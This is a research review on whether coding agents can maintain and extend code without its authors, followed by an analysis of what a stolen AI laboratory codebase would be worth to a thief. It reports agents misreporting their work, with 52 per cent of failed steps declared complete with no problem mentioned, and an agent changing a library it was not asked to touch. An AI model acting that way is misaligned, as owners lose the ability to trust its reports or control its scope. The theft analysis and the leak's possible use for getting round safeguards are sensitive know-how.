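Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, starts from the fact that a model does not change while somebody works with it, so any continuity comes from text that the tools feed back to it. Burke says that on Naur's view the model therefore cannot learn the program's theory, and the human programmer has to hold all of it in mind. He then takes up Knuth's rival view, that good prose can convey a program's theory, and builds an environment called notlob that keeps the explanation, the code and the tests in one file.

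*Knowledge as Code* draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that if an agent carries nothing over between sessions, any theory it works from has to be stored somewhere else, and that most of it is in the code.

This argument shows where an agent's theory would have to be, but not that the agent has one. An agent might manage without a theory, as the programmers who took over group B's compiler apparently did for ten years. Or it might use the code to build its own theory in each session, which may differ from the authors', and lose it at the end. The paper also concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed, and leaves them to comments, which no machine checks. Running the invented training script can confirm that it skips batches with a loss above 12, but not that a comment gives the right reason.

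The paper's measurements don't settle the matter either. The paper traces distinctive names and numbers in 24,957 edits, all made by one developer's coding agents, to where they first appeared. In 11.6 per cent of the edits, at least one came from the output of a program the agent had run. Another 31.4 per cent used only names and numbers the agent had found by printing existing files. The remaining 57 per cent count as prior knowledge, but this category mixes what the model learned in training with what the agent read through other tools, so it doesn't show how much the project's own text contributed.

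### Why fixing one bug proves little

The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench, gives an agent a software project and a report of a problem, then runs tests on the agent's fix. The projects are public and often famous, so a model may have been trained on their code, years of discussion about them, and sometimes the very fix it has to produce. In Naur's terms, such a model is closer to someone with some knowledge of the original theory than to a stranger. High scores therefore don't necessarily refute Naur, even though the agent has had no contact with the authors.

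The tests are also unreliable. In 2024, OpenAI had people check a sample of the tasks, and they flagged 38.3 per cent for unclear descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject a valid solution, according to Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*. OpenAI then published SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of tasks that had passed the check. Unfair tests can reward memory over understanding, because an agent that reproduces the original fix from memory will pass them, while one that understood the program and solved the problem differently may fail.

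We would learn little about extending a program even from a flawless version of the benchmark. Every task starts from code that the human developers have kept in order, so an agent never has to build on its own patches.

### Larger changes to other people's code

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on larger tasks. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent gets the code of an established Python project at one release and the notes for the next release, and has to make all the changes. The projects average 78,000 lines, and the developers' own changes touched 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9 per cent of these tasks, compared with 72.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The best of the 18 models, GPT-5.4, solved 25 per cent.

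Weaker models struggled with their tools and with syntax, while stronger ones more often failed by misreading the release notes. So as models improved, the difficulty partly shifted from handling the code to working out what its authors wanted. Human programmers new to the code might misread the same notes, but the comparison doesn't include any. Newer models would probably score higher.

Each of the 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from one version of a project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits away. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and another agent implements them. Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half. However, the agents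 were not allowed to run the tests themselves, and a programmer who works on inherited code without running its tests can expect to break things too.

A similar pattern appears with smaller changes. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects, most of them no more than a few thousand lines long. In one part of the study, agents made the later changes starting from the human developers' code. Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, running the model GPT-5.6-Luna, made 55 per cent of these changes correctly, but it made the change correctly and also kept the behaviour from earlier changes intact in only 41 per cent of cases. The developers' code had passed all the earlier tests, which the agent could not see, so in about one case in seven the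 agent made the new change correctly but broke something that had worked before.

Agents often successfully modify small programs whose authors they can't consult. In Naur's terms, the program text must contain much of what a maintainer needs.

In an older trial, the developers already had the theory of the code they worked on. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own repositories and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools. One possible reason is that they knew things about their repositories that were not written down anywhere for a tool to read. The figure is now out of date, as METR reported in 2026 that AI was probably making developers faster. It could not say by how much, because so many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI.

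Fast translations of whole programs are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a program loses its authors. In July 2026 Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, moved from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had joined Anthropic with his team when the company bought the project the previous December. Bun still had the people who held its theory, so nobody had to revive that theory. Checking the old version could also answer most questions about what the new one should do, as checking the original game did for OpenTTD.

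Code written by strangers gives a better test of migration. Thirteen of the 69 tasks that Zeng and colleagues built require an agent to move an old open-source program through successive versions of the software it runs on. One program, CityVoice, has to move from version 4.0 of the web framework Rails to version 8.1. An attempt counts only if the agent completes every step, and the best models did so in 19.2 per cent of attempts. In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library it hadn't been asked to change, and two web requests went to the wrong place. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. It didn't need to know why the original behaved as it did, because it could see that the behaviour had changed.

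### When agents inherit from agents

Group B's compiler decayed because each set of changes became the starting point for the next. Pan and colleagues tested whether agents' code decays the same way. They ran every later task twice with the same agent and tests, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. Each run began in a fresh session, so only the code carried over. The study covered five coding systems with two models each.

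The table counts a later task as a success only if all the earlier tests pass as well.

| State of the agent's own starting code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents did much worse when they started from their own code than from the developers', almost entirely because their own code was already broken. They hardly ever repaired the faults they inherited, which nobody had told them about. The faults also interfered with new work. On the tasks in the middle row, agents completed the new change itself 7.6 percentage points less often from their own code than from the developers'. Where their own code had passed every earlier test, they did as well with it as with the developers'.

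This fits poorly with Naur's view that correct changes can still ruin a program for later work. But his example took place over ten years, while in this study at most two changes came before the last one, and the typical change was 17 lines long. Individual cases in the study do resemble his. In one, the task was to make a scheduling program work under Python 3. The human developer defined the necessary names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines inside one function that the task used. The agent later failed a task when it started from its own version of the code, but solved the same task when it started from the developer's.

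The structure of code changes over longer sequences of extensions. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them two to seven times, keeping only the code between sessions. One task starts with a tool that searches Python files. The next step adds JavaScript and C++, and later steps add searching by grammatical structure and three more languages. An agent that has written Python's rules into every function then has to rewrite much of its code to support the other languages.

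They measure what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions which are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

```
weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)
```

Erosion is the combined weight of the functions with more than ten paths, divided by the weight of all functions. Suppose a program has nine simple functions with 2 paths and 9 lines each, so each weighs 6, and one big function with 12 paths and 36 lines, which weighs 72. Erosion is 72/126, or 57 per cent. If an agent adds the next feature to the big function, bringing it to 20 paths and 64 lines, the function's weight rises to 160 and erosion rises to 75 per cent. Writing the feature as new small functions would have lowered erosion.

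Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of 473 human-written repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human code. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. This is very similar to what happens when somebody who doesn't understand a compiler keeps bypassing its table of operators.

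The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The agents were building new programs and adding a whole feature at each step, while the human figures come from commits to existing repositories, and many of those commits would have been small. A team of people working through the same 36 problems would be a better control. The study also doesn't show that erosion caused the later failures. Pan and colleagues looked for features of an agent's earlier code, including its complexity, that made the next task more likely to fail, and found none with a clear effect. There is good evidence that agents' code gets messier as they extend it, but so far only weak evidence that this causes them to fail at later tasks.

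Zeng and colleagues built the longest chains, with 5 to 15 steps and two to four hours for each. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8 per cent of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5 per cent of its attempts. If each step had an independent 56.8 per cent chance of passing, the model would finish an eight-step task only about once in a hundred attempts. But successes were clustered, with agents across all the models passing 70.2 per cent of steps that followed a success and 14.1 per cent of steps that followed a failure. An early mistake may spoil what comes after it, or some tasks may be easier from start to finish. Running each step on its own, starting from correct code, would help to tell these explanations apart, but Zeng and colleagues have not yet done this.

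Agents did worst on tasks where a new version of a standard changes what the program must do. One such task is to write an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then update it through later versions up to 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduces a separate integer type, which changes the results of some arithmetic. The nine models together succeeded in 2.9 per cent of their attempts at such tasks, and 16 of the 20 tasks had no successful attempt. These tasks are the closest in these benchmarks to extending a program in a way its original design didn't provide for.

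### Notes for the next session

If agents forget everything, one remedy is to leave them notes. Many repositories now contain a context file, a page of instructions that the tools give the agent when a session starts. Such a file could include the reason the training script has a loss limit and a warning for the next agent to check that limit before enlarging the vocabulary.

In the closest experiments, Orlanski and colleagues gave some agents a general list of bad habits to avoid. The average erosion of GPT-5.5's code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. For most of the models tested, the code started out better with the instructions but still got worse over time. General advice about tidy code doesn't contain a theory of any particular program, so we can learn little from these results about notes that explain one.

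*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that giving agents memories saved from other kinds of coding work improved their results only slightly, by 3.7 per cent on average. General routines for checking one's work carried over better than detailed records of what an agent had done, which sometimes made results worse. But there is no reason to expect details of one project to help with another. It would be more useful to test whether such details help the next agent on the same project.

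Burke's notlob was made for that purpose, though so far he has only anecdotes to report. Several of them resemble what happened with group B. New keywords belonged in the file that defined the grammar of notlob's language, but the agents that helped build notlob handled many of them in a separate layer of Python code until someone moved them back. In a game written in notlob, the prose stated formal properties that the program depended on, but no agent turned them into tests. Burke saw the same neglect in other projects, and each time a person had to notice it and step in.

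The files contained the information, as group B's documentation had, but that was not enough. However, when Burke asked agents to criticise his projects, they found places where the prose and the code no longer matched. Perhaps agents are better at checking a program against its stated design when asked to than at keeping the design in mind while they work on something else.

### What agents get from the text

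Agents can evidently recover much of a program's structure from its files, since they find the right place for many changes in projects they have no notes on. They recover behaviour even more reliably, by running the program or comparing it with an older version. They can often also work out what a function or line does for the code around it. An agent that read the training script could probably do the arithmetic that links the limit of 12 to a vocabulary of 50,000.

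Coding agents seem to have more difficulty with how a program relates to the world outside it. One of Burke's projects uses the positions of the stars to recalculate the date of a poem attributed to Sappho. The agent noticed almost at once that two parts of his sketch used inconsistent data types. But it did not question a doubtful assumption in his specification about the direction of a mountain from Mytilene, and built it into the program. The agent could find the inconsistency by reading the text, but it would have needed a reason to look at a map to check the direction.

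Agents can also treat existing code as the authority on what it should do. In one task set by Zeng and colleagues, the documentation of a library for three-dimensional scans specified that a certain value should be 0. The agent saw the program produce "not a number", accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. The maintainers Robillard interviewed also had trouble distinguishing what code does from what it should do, but they knew they were guessing. In 52 per cent of the failed steps that Zeng and colleagues examined, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. A new owner therefore can't rely on an agent's report to learn which parts of a program the agent has misunderstood.

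For the reasons that nobody wrote down, these benchmarks offer no evidence either way, because their designers took care to remove the problem. Pan and colleagues had reviewers confirm that every hidden test checks something the instructions require. Zeng and colleagues tied each step to a public specification, a release history or the behaviour of an existing program. This makes the tests fair, but it also means that an agent never needs to know which alternative the authors rejected, what use they had in mind but never described, or which accident an odd-looking line prevents. An agent can suggest a reason for such a line. Nobody has shown that its suggestions match the authors' reasons more often than a good engineer's guesses would. (If an agent wrote the line in the first place, there may be no human reason to recover.)

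Researchers could test this with programs whose authors are still available. They would ask the authors privately about lines that look arbitrary, choose the lines whose reasons aren't recorded in any file, and give agents and human newcomers changes that are safe only for someone who knows those reasons. Neither group would know the reasons, but both could suspect that a line is there for a reason and leave it alone or ask before deleting it. The experiment would measure how often each group does so.

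## What a stolen AI codebase would still be good for

An AI laboratory's training code turns data into a model. Its serving code, also called an inference engine, runs the finished model for users by dividing it among many chips and scheduling thousands of requests. Many laboratories also write products around their models, such as coding agents. A thief who copied the repositories would probably get all this code but not the models' parameters, which are enormous files that teams usually store elsewhere. The serving code would then have no model to run, but the thief could adapt it to one whose parameters have been published.

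A thief who ran stolen training code would get, at best, a model like one the laboratory already has, and would have to pay for the same amount of computing. Modifying the code might mean adapting it to other chips or other data. A thief with ambitions in AI would most want to extend it, which would mean training better models than the laboratory had.

### Why one change affects the rest

In an ordinary program, a good boundary between two modules lets a programmer change one without studying the other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to explain why such boundaries tend to fail in systems that learn from data. A learning procedure adjusts all parts of a model to fit one another, so changing one input may change the best weights for the others. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything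 Changes Everything", and also applies it to the settings of the learning procedure and the choice of data.

Suppose the invented laboratory has replaced its fixed loss limit with a rule that skips any batch whose loss is more than 0.2 above the recent average. In the laboratory's runs, the standard deviation of the loss between batches is 0.05, so the limit is four standard deviations above the average. If the losses follow a bell curve, the rule skips about one ordinary batch in 30,000. A thief with a quarter as many chips makes each batch a quarter of the size. Averages over fewer examples vary more, so the standard deviation doubles to 0.1. The limit is now only two standard deviations above the average, and the rule skips about one batch in 44. The skipped batches will tend to be the ones with the hardest text.

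Nobody has edited the rule, and the error curve looks healthy. The thief could have kept the original batch size by having each chip process four portions of data before every adjustment, though this would make the run slower. But they would have needed to know that the batch size mattered. Sculley and colleagues warned that limits of this kind, set by hand, may stop being valid when a model learns from new data.

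Programmers who inherit a compiler can learn by changing it and running it, which takes a few seconds per attempt. A change to training code may need days on expensive chips before anyone can tell whether it made the model worse. Even then the result may be unclear, because two runs of the same code differ slightly due to chance and the order in which parallel chips finish their work. The thief can still practise on small models, but some problems appear only in large ones.

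Sculley and colleagues described prediction systems that predate large language models, and they gave examples rather than measurements. They thought a mature system might contain at most 5 per cent machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. That proportion may be wrong for a modern laboratory, but the CACE principle should still apply, because a language model's parts also adjust to one another during training.

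### What the laboratory knows that the code does not contain

Some of the laboratory's theory is in its configuration values. Sculley and colleagues observed that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that engineers often treat these lines as an afterthought. In one example, a system had recorded an input incorrectly for a few days in September, so anyone choosing training data had to know about those days. A laboratory's repository may contain hundreds of configuration files from successful runs, failed runs and runs that never started. A stranger would have to work out which file produced the model that customers use, and whether an engineer changed a setting by hand during the run.

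A stolen codebase would also contain records of failed experiments. Engineers often test an idea by adding a branch to the main code with a switch to turn it on, because this takes less work than building a separate version. Sculley and colleagues say that teams try many such branches once and then abandon them. They mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete branches behaved unexpectedly.

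Someone who finds a switch turned off can't tell whether the idea failed, whether it worked but came too late for the last model, or whether nobody tested it. If the code has 200 such switches and a fair test of each takes 5,000 hours on one chip, testing them all takes a million chip-hours, or $2 million at $2 an hour. This would still miss any ideas that work only in combination. Someone with a copy of the laboratory's experiment log could answer most of these questions for almost nothing. The knowledge is relational, in Collins's sense, and in this case somebody may well have written it down outside the code.

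The people on call also know things that are hard to find in the files. They watch a training run day and night, and when a chip fails or the loss jumps, they decide whether to wait, restart or return to an earlier copy of the model. Some of this knowledge can be written down. K2-V2's developers, for example, published their rule for wide and narrow spikes. It is unclear how much of this knowledge is impossible to write down, and we shouldn't assume that most of it is.

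Finally, the code is tailored to the laboratory's own cluster (its linked chips and the software that manages them). The best public account of this comes from a laboratory that considered giving its code away.

### Why DeepSeek did not publish its engine

In April 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek posted a short statement, *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, in its repository. It had considered publishing the full engine that served its models, and gave three reasons for not doing so.

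- The engine had diverged from its public base. DeepSeek had started from an early version of vLLM, an open-source engine, more than a year before, and had customised it so heavily for its own models that it was difficult to extend for wider use.
- It relied on DeepSeek's internal infrastructure, including its cluster management tools, so other people could not practically deploy it without significant modifications.
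- DeepSeek described itself as a small research team without the time to maintain a large open-source project.

It decided instead to turn reusable parts into independent libraries and to contribute its improvements to existing projects.

This is first-hand evidence that a laboratory's working code may not run elsewhere without changes. Anyone who obtains an engine like DeepSeek's has to modify it before running it, which requires understanding at least the parts that deal with the cluster.

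But a publisher's reasons differ from a thief's needs. DeepSeek had to think about thousands of users with different models and machines, while a thief needs one installation that works. Heavy customisation is a drawback for the public, but it could be just what a thief wants, especially one who plans to serve DeepSeek's models, whose parameters are public. A thief also has no duty to maintain the code for anyone else. The reliance on internal infrastructure matters to both. If the theft included the cluster tools, the thief would have to get those working as well, and if it didn't, somebody would have to write replacements. The statement doesn't say how long either job would take, and "significant modifications" could mean weeks or a year. (DeepSeek may also have had commercial reasons that it did not mention.)

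Some pieces of the system were easy to reuse elsewhere. DeepSeek (2025) had already released several of them in February, including a file system, a communications library and DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices and has a core of about 300 lines. Like the two parts of Netscape's browser that survived the rewrite, these pieces have clear boundaries. A thief who couldn't get the whole engine to work might therefore still extract useful components.

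Releases like these also make stolen serving code less useful. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has published its serving system, Mooncake. Someone who wants to serve a model can start with public software that has documentation and active developers, so the stolen code is useful only where it does something better.

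### Reading the code for ideas

A thief may not need to run stolen code to benefit from it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source of Claude Code, its coding agent. Version 2.1.88 of the public package included a source map, a file that lets people recover the original source from the compressed program (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026). The exposure covered about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files but not the parameters of Anthropic's models (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the exposure and blamed human error in packaging. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* says people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub before Anthropic removed it.

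Anyone could already install and run Claude Code, so the exposure mainly let people see how it works. Nolan notes that a competitor could learn from the design to improve its own products, and a security researcher she interviewed thought that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help attackers get around its safeguards. Neither the competitor nor the attackers would need a team that can maintain the program. The 40,000 copies show that many people wanted the code, but that count doesn't show how many of them could extend it.

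*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people can learn by reading source code. It uses a circulated copy of Claude Code's source to describe the program's 43 tools, its permission system and how it starts other agents to help with a task, and to compare it with ten other agent programs. The paper doesn't benchmark the programs, but it does find rivals copying one another. For instance, OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for its hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands. This doesn't show that OpenAI used the exposed source, because Anthropic documents those names for users.

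Ideas from training code could be more valuable. A single line might set the proportion of computer code in the training data, a value the laboratory spent months finding. A rival can test that value without knowing why it works, by training a series of small models with and without the change and estimating the effect on a large one. Meta used this method to evaluate its own new training methods in 2026. Under the CACE principle, a value that works well with the laboratory's other settings may do nothing, or do harm, with the rival's. But testing the value takes less time and computing than searching for it from scratch.

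Losing the authors therefore matters least when someone only reads the code. Naur's argument hardly applies here, because the reader already has a theory of a different program and just wants to improve that one.

An idea's value also depends on which part of the system it comes from. Barbaste and colleagues point to Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines whose reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times longer. The figures are self-reported and involve different models and dates. Still, they suggest that most of the 500,000 lines in Claude Code handle things such as safety, error recovery and cost, and that the ability to solve the tasks comes mostly from the model, which a thief with only the agent program would not have.

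### Four holders

How useful a stolen copy is depends on what else its holder has. The table compares four holders. All four can pay for chips and hire good programmers, who may use coding agents, but only the rival laboratory has trained large models before. The judgements are inferences from other kinds of software and a few events at laboratories, because nobody has published a study of what happened to a stolen training system.

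| Holder | Run | Modify | Extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Small tools soon, the training system after months of adaptation | Local changes, with a risk of unnoticed damage to the model | Unlikely for long |
| Code, documents and experiment logs | Similar adaptation, with past results to check against | Better, if people find the right record | Possible, after a slow start |
| Code and a former team member | Considerably sooner | Good in the parts that person knew | Possible in those parts, for a while |
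| Rival laboratory with the code | Fairly soon, but seldom worth doing | Good | Able to, but more likely to take the ideas |

A team with only the code has to replace whatever the laboratory's cluster provided, as DeepSeek's statement implies. It also has to find the right versions of the dependencies, and missing dependencies stopped most of the old Java snapshots from compiling. "Months" is a guess based on the size of that job. The team could make many local changes, since coding agents often succeed at these using only the text and the running program. But it would struggle to notice damage like that in the smaller-batches example, because every test of the code would still pass.

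A thief is less likely to succeed at extending the code. In Avelino's study, newcomers alone revived only about one in six of the projects that had lost their core developers, and most of the revived projects were small. OpenTTD's volunteers could check their work against the original game, but a thief who has never seen the laboratory's training runs has no such reference. The laboratory's published test scores are a crude substitute, since a low score shows that something is wrong but not where.

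Experiment logs would help a thief catch faults that produce no error message. If the log shows a loss of 2.31 after 10,000 steps and the thief's run, with the same settings and data, has a loss of 2.38, something is different. The thief can then look for the fault on the second day instead of after three months. The logs also list the ideas that failed, so the thief doesn't have to pay to test them again.

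Documents should also help with modifying the code, judging by the students in Ottawa who misplaced fewer changes when they had design diagrams. But people might not find what they needed. A laboratory's documents and logs might run to millions of pages, and group B overlooked the relevant facilities in a much smaller set. Coding agents can search such an archive in minutes, but Burke's anecdotes suggest that they may not consult a design while working on something else. The least certain entry in the table is whether such an archive would be enough for extending the system, and the experiment with the four teams would be most informative on that question.

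A former team member could review the thief's proposed changes, as group A did for group B, and say which switches are dead and which configuration file matters. The loss of the authors would then be only partial, in Robillard's terms, and adapting the code should take much less time. But one person knows only part of a large system. An expert in data preparation may know little about how the code divides a model among chips. A little guidance may not help much, since the followers Mockus studied made fewer than half as many monthly changes as their predecessors even when the code stayed at one site. The former member's knowledge also becomes less useful over time, because the authors keep changing the original and she forgets.

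Naur would expect this holder to extend the codebase better than the one with documents and logs. But the evidence doesn't support a firm ranking, because a searchable record of every experiment contains many facts that no single employee remembers.

The rival laboratory is the most capable holder in the table. Its engineers know what a training system has to do and have already learned many of the same lessons, so they can build a working theory of somebody else's code the fastest. Two public cases support this. DeepSeek turned vLLM, which it had not written, into the engine behind its own models. Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five agent programs and finds that Qwen Code now has the most comprehensive system of hooks, with 12 types of event.

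Both laboratories started from code that its authors had published for others to use, with documentation and a public record of changes. A stolen codebase would be harder to learn. A rival would also already have a system that its own staff understand, and stolen code in a product could become evidence in court, so the rival would gain more from reading the code than from extending it.

### Laboratories that rebuilt their own systems

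Two laboratories announced in 2026 that they had rebuilt, or were rebuilding, what they already owned. xAI seems at first to be a good test of Naur's argument, because its founders had been leaving. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers. In March Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

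However, the news reports describe changes to staff and organisation. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), for example, covers the company's division into four areas. None of the reports describes engineers rewriting code because nobody left could understand it, and Musk blamed the original construction. The case is therefore not evidence for or against Naur's view.

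Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a letter from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, about SpaceX's purchase of xAI. The group argued that the departures from xAI should have prompted SpaceX to consider whether xAI's assets had lost value, but it did not show that they had.

Meta certainly rebuilt its code. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company rebuilt its system for pretraining, the main stage of training, over nine months. The Next Web (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, listed new infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also rebuilt the team from the ground up. But Meta does not give lost knowledge as a reason for the rebuild, and it wanted much better models than its old system had produced.

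Meta had its old code, its records and at least some of the old staff, and still decided to replace the system. If the owner finds that worthwhile, a thief with a copy of the old code has even less reason to preserve it. The nine months also give a rough idea of how much time a rich and experienced laboratory saves by stealing a training system. If it can build a new one in nine months, a stolen one that takes six months to adapt saves it three months.

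### Code that models wrote

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. *SDAD* (2026) points out that no audited public figure shows how much of the exposed Claude Code came from models. The share of code a model wrote also doesn't measure its share of the decisions, since a person may have chosen the design and asked the model to write it.

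Machine-written code could be easier to take over than code written by people. To get useful work from an agent, engineers have to explain in writing what they want, and often why, while two colleagues might have settled the same matter in conversation. If the laboratory keeps these instructions and the agents' replies, it has a record of its decisions that few human teams have. A thief would benefit only by stealing this record too, because most of it is probably not in the repository.

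Some choices in the code may never have had a reason. An agent asked to protect a training run against loss spikes might add a limit of 12 because similar numbers were common in the code it learned from, and then write a confident comment about numerical stability. A thief who believed the comment would be worse off than if there were no comment.

When a model wrote the code, its author is also partly available to a thief. Nobody else can hire a copy of Ana when she leaves the invented laboratory, but anyone with access to the model can ask it to explain the code, and it will have the same habits that produced the code. The model has no record of the original session, so its explanation is a reconstruction, and the laboratory may have used an unreleased model. Still, the gap in understanding between the authors and the thief is narrower than it was when people wrote every line, provided the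 stolen files also contain the reasons for the main research decisions. People at the laboratory still make many of those decisions, and a thief would most need to understand them to extend the system.

### How long a copy stays useful

A stolen codebase loses value as the field advances, even if the thief understands it perfectly. Meta says its new methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, which it released about a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the computing. If the improvement came at a steady rate, six months' progress would cut the computing needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A thief who spent six months getting year-old methods to work would then be 18 months behind, and would need about 32 times as much computing as someone with current methods.

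That estimate probably overstates the thief's disadvantage. Meta reported the figure itself, and it may have improved faster than the field because it was catching up with its competitors. If the true rate were threefold a year, being 18 months behind would multiply the cost by about five. A thief who started with the laboratory's newest code and took six months would pay about 1.7 times as much.

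Agent programs change quickly too. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July versions of eight agent programs and had to substantially revise three of their April findings, but much of the programs' design stayed the same. Different parts of a codebase probably age at different rates. A good data storage design may last for years, while a training recipe can be out of date within months.

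Slow revival is therefore a bigger problem when progress is fast. If a team needs a year to build a theory good enough for extending the code, but the code is worth extending for only nine months, the team will be ready too late. Better coding agents could help it build the theory faster, but the laboratory has them too and may use them to make the stolen code obsolete sooner. Delay matters less if a rival only reads the code for ideas, because it can test an idea within days of the theft.

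The short life of a copy matters least to a holder who was already far behind. A group that has never trained a large model might still want a two-year-old system, if it could run it. It also matters less to a thief with continuing access to the repository, who gets the authors' improvements as they make them and doesn't need to extend the code alone. But the thief has to reconcile each new version with the changes they have made for their own cluster, and those changes accumulate. DeepSeek had legitimate access to every new version of vLLM, yet after little more than a year its engine had diverged too far from vLLM for DeepSeek to publish the whole engine.
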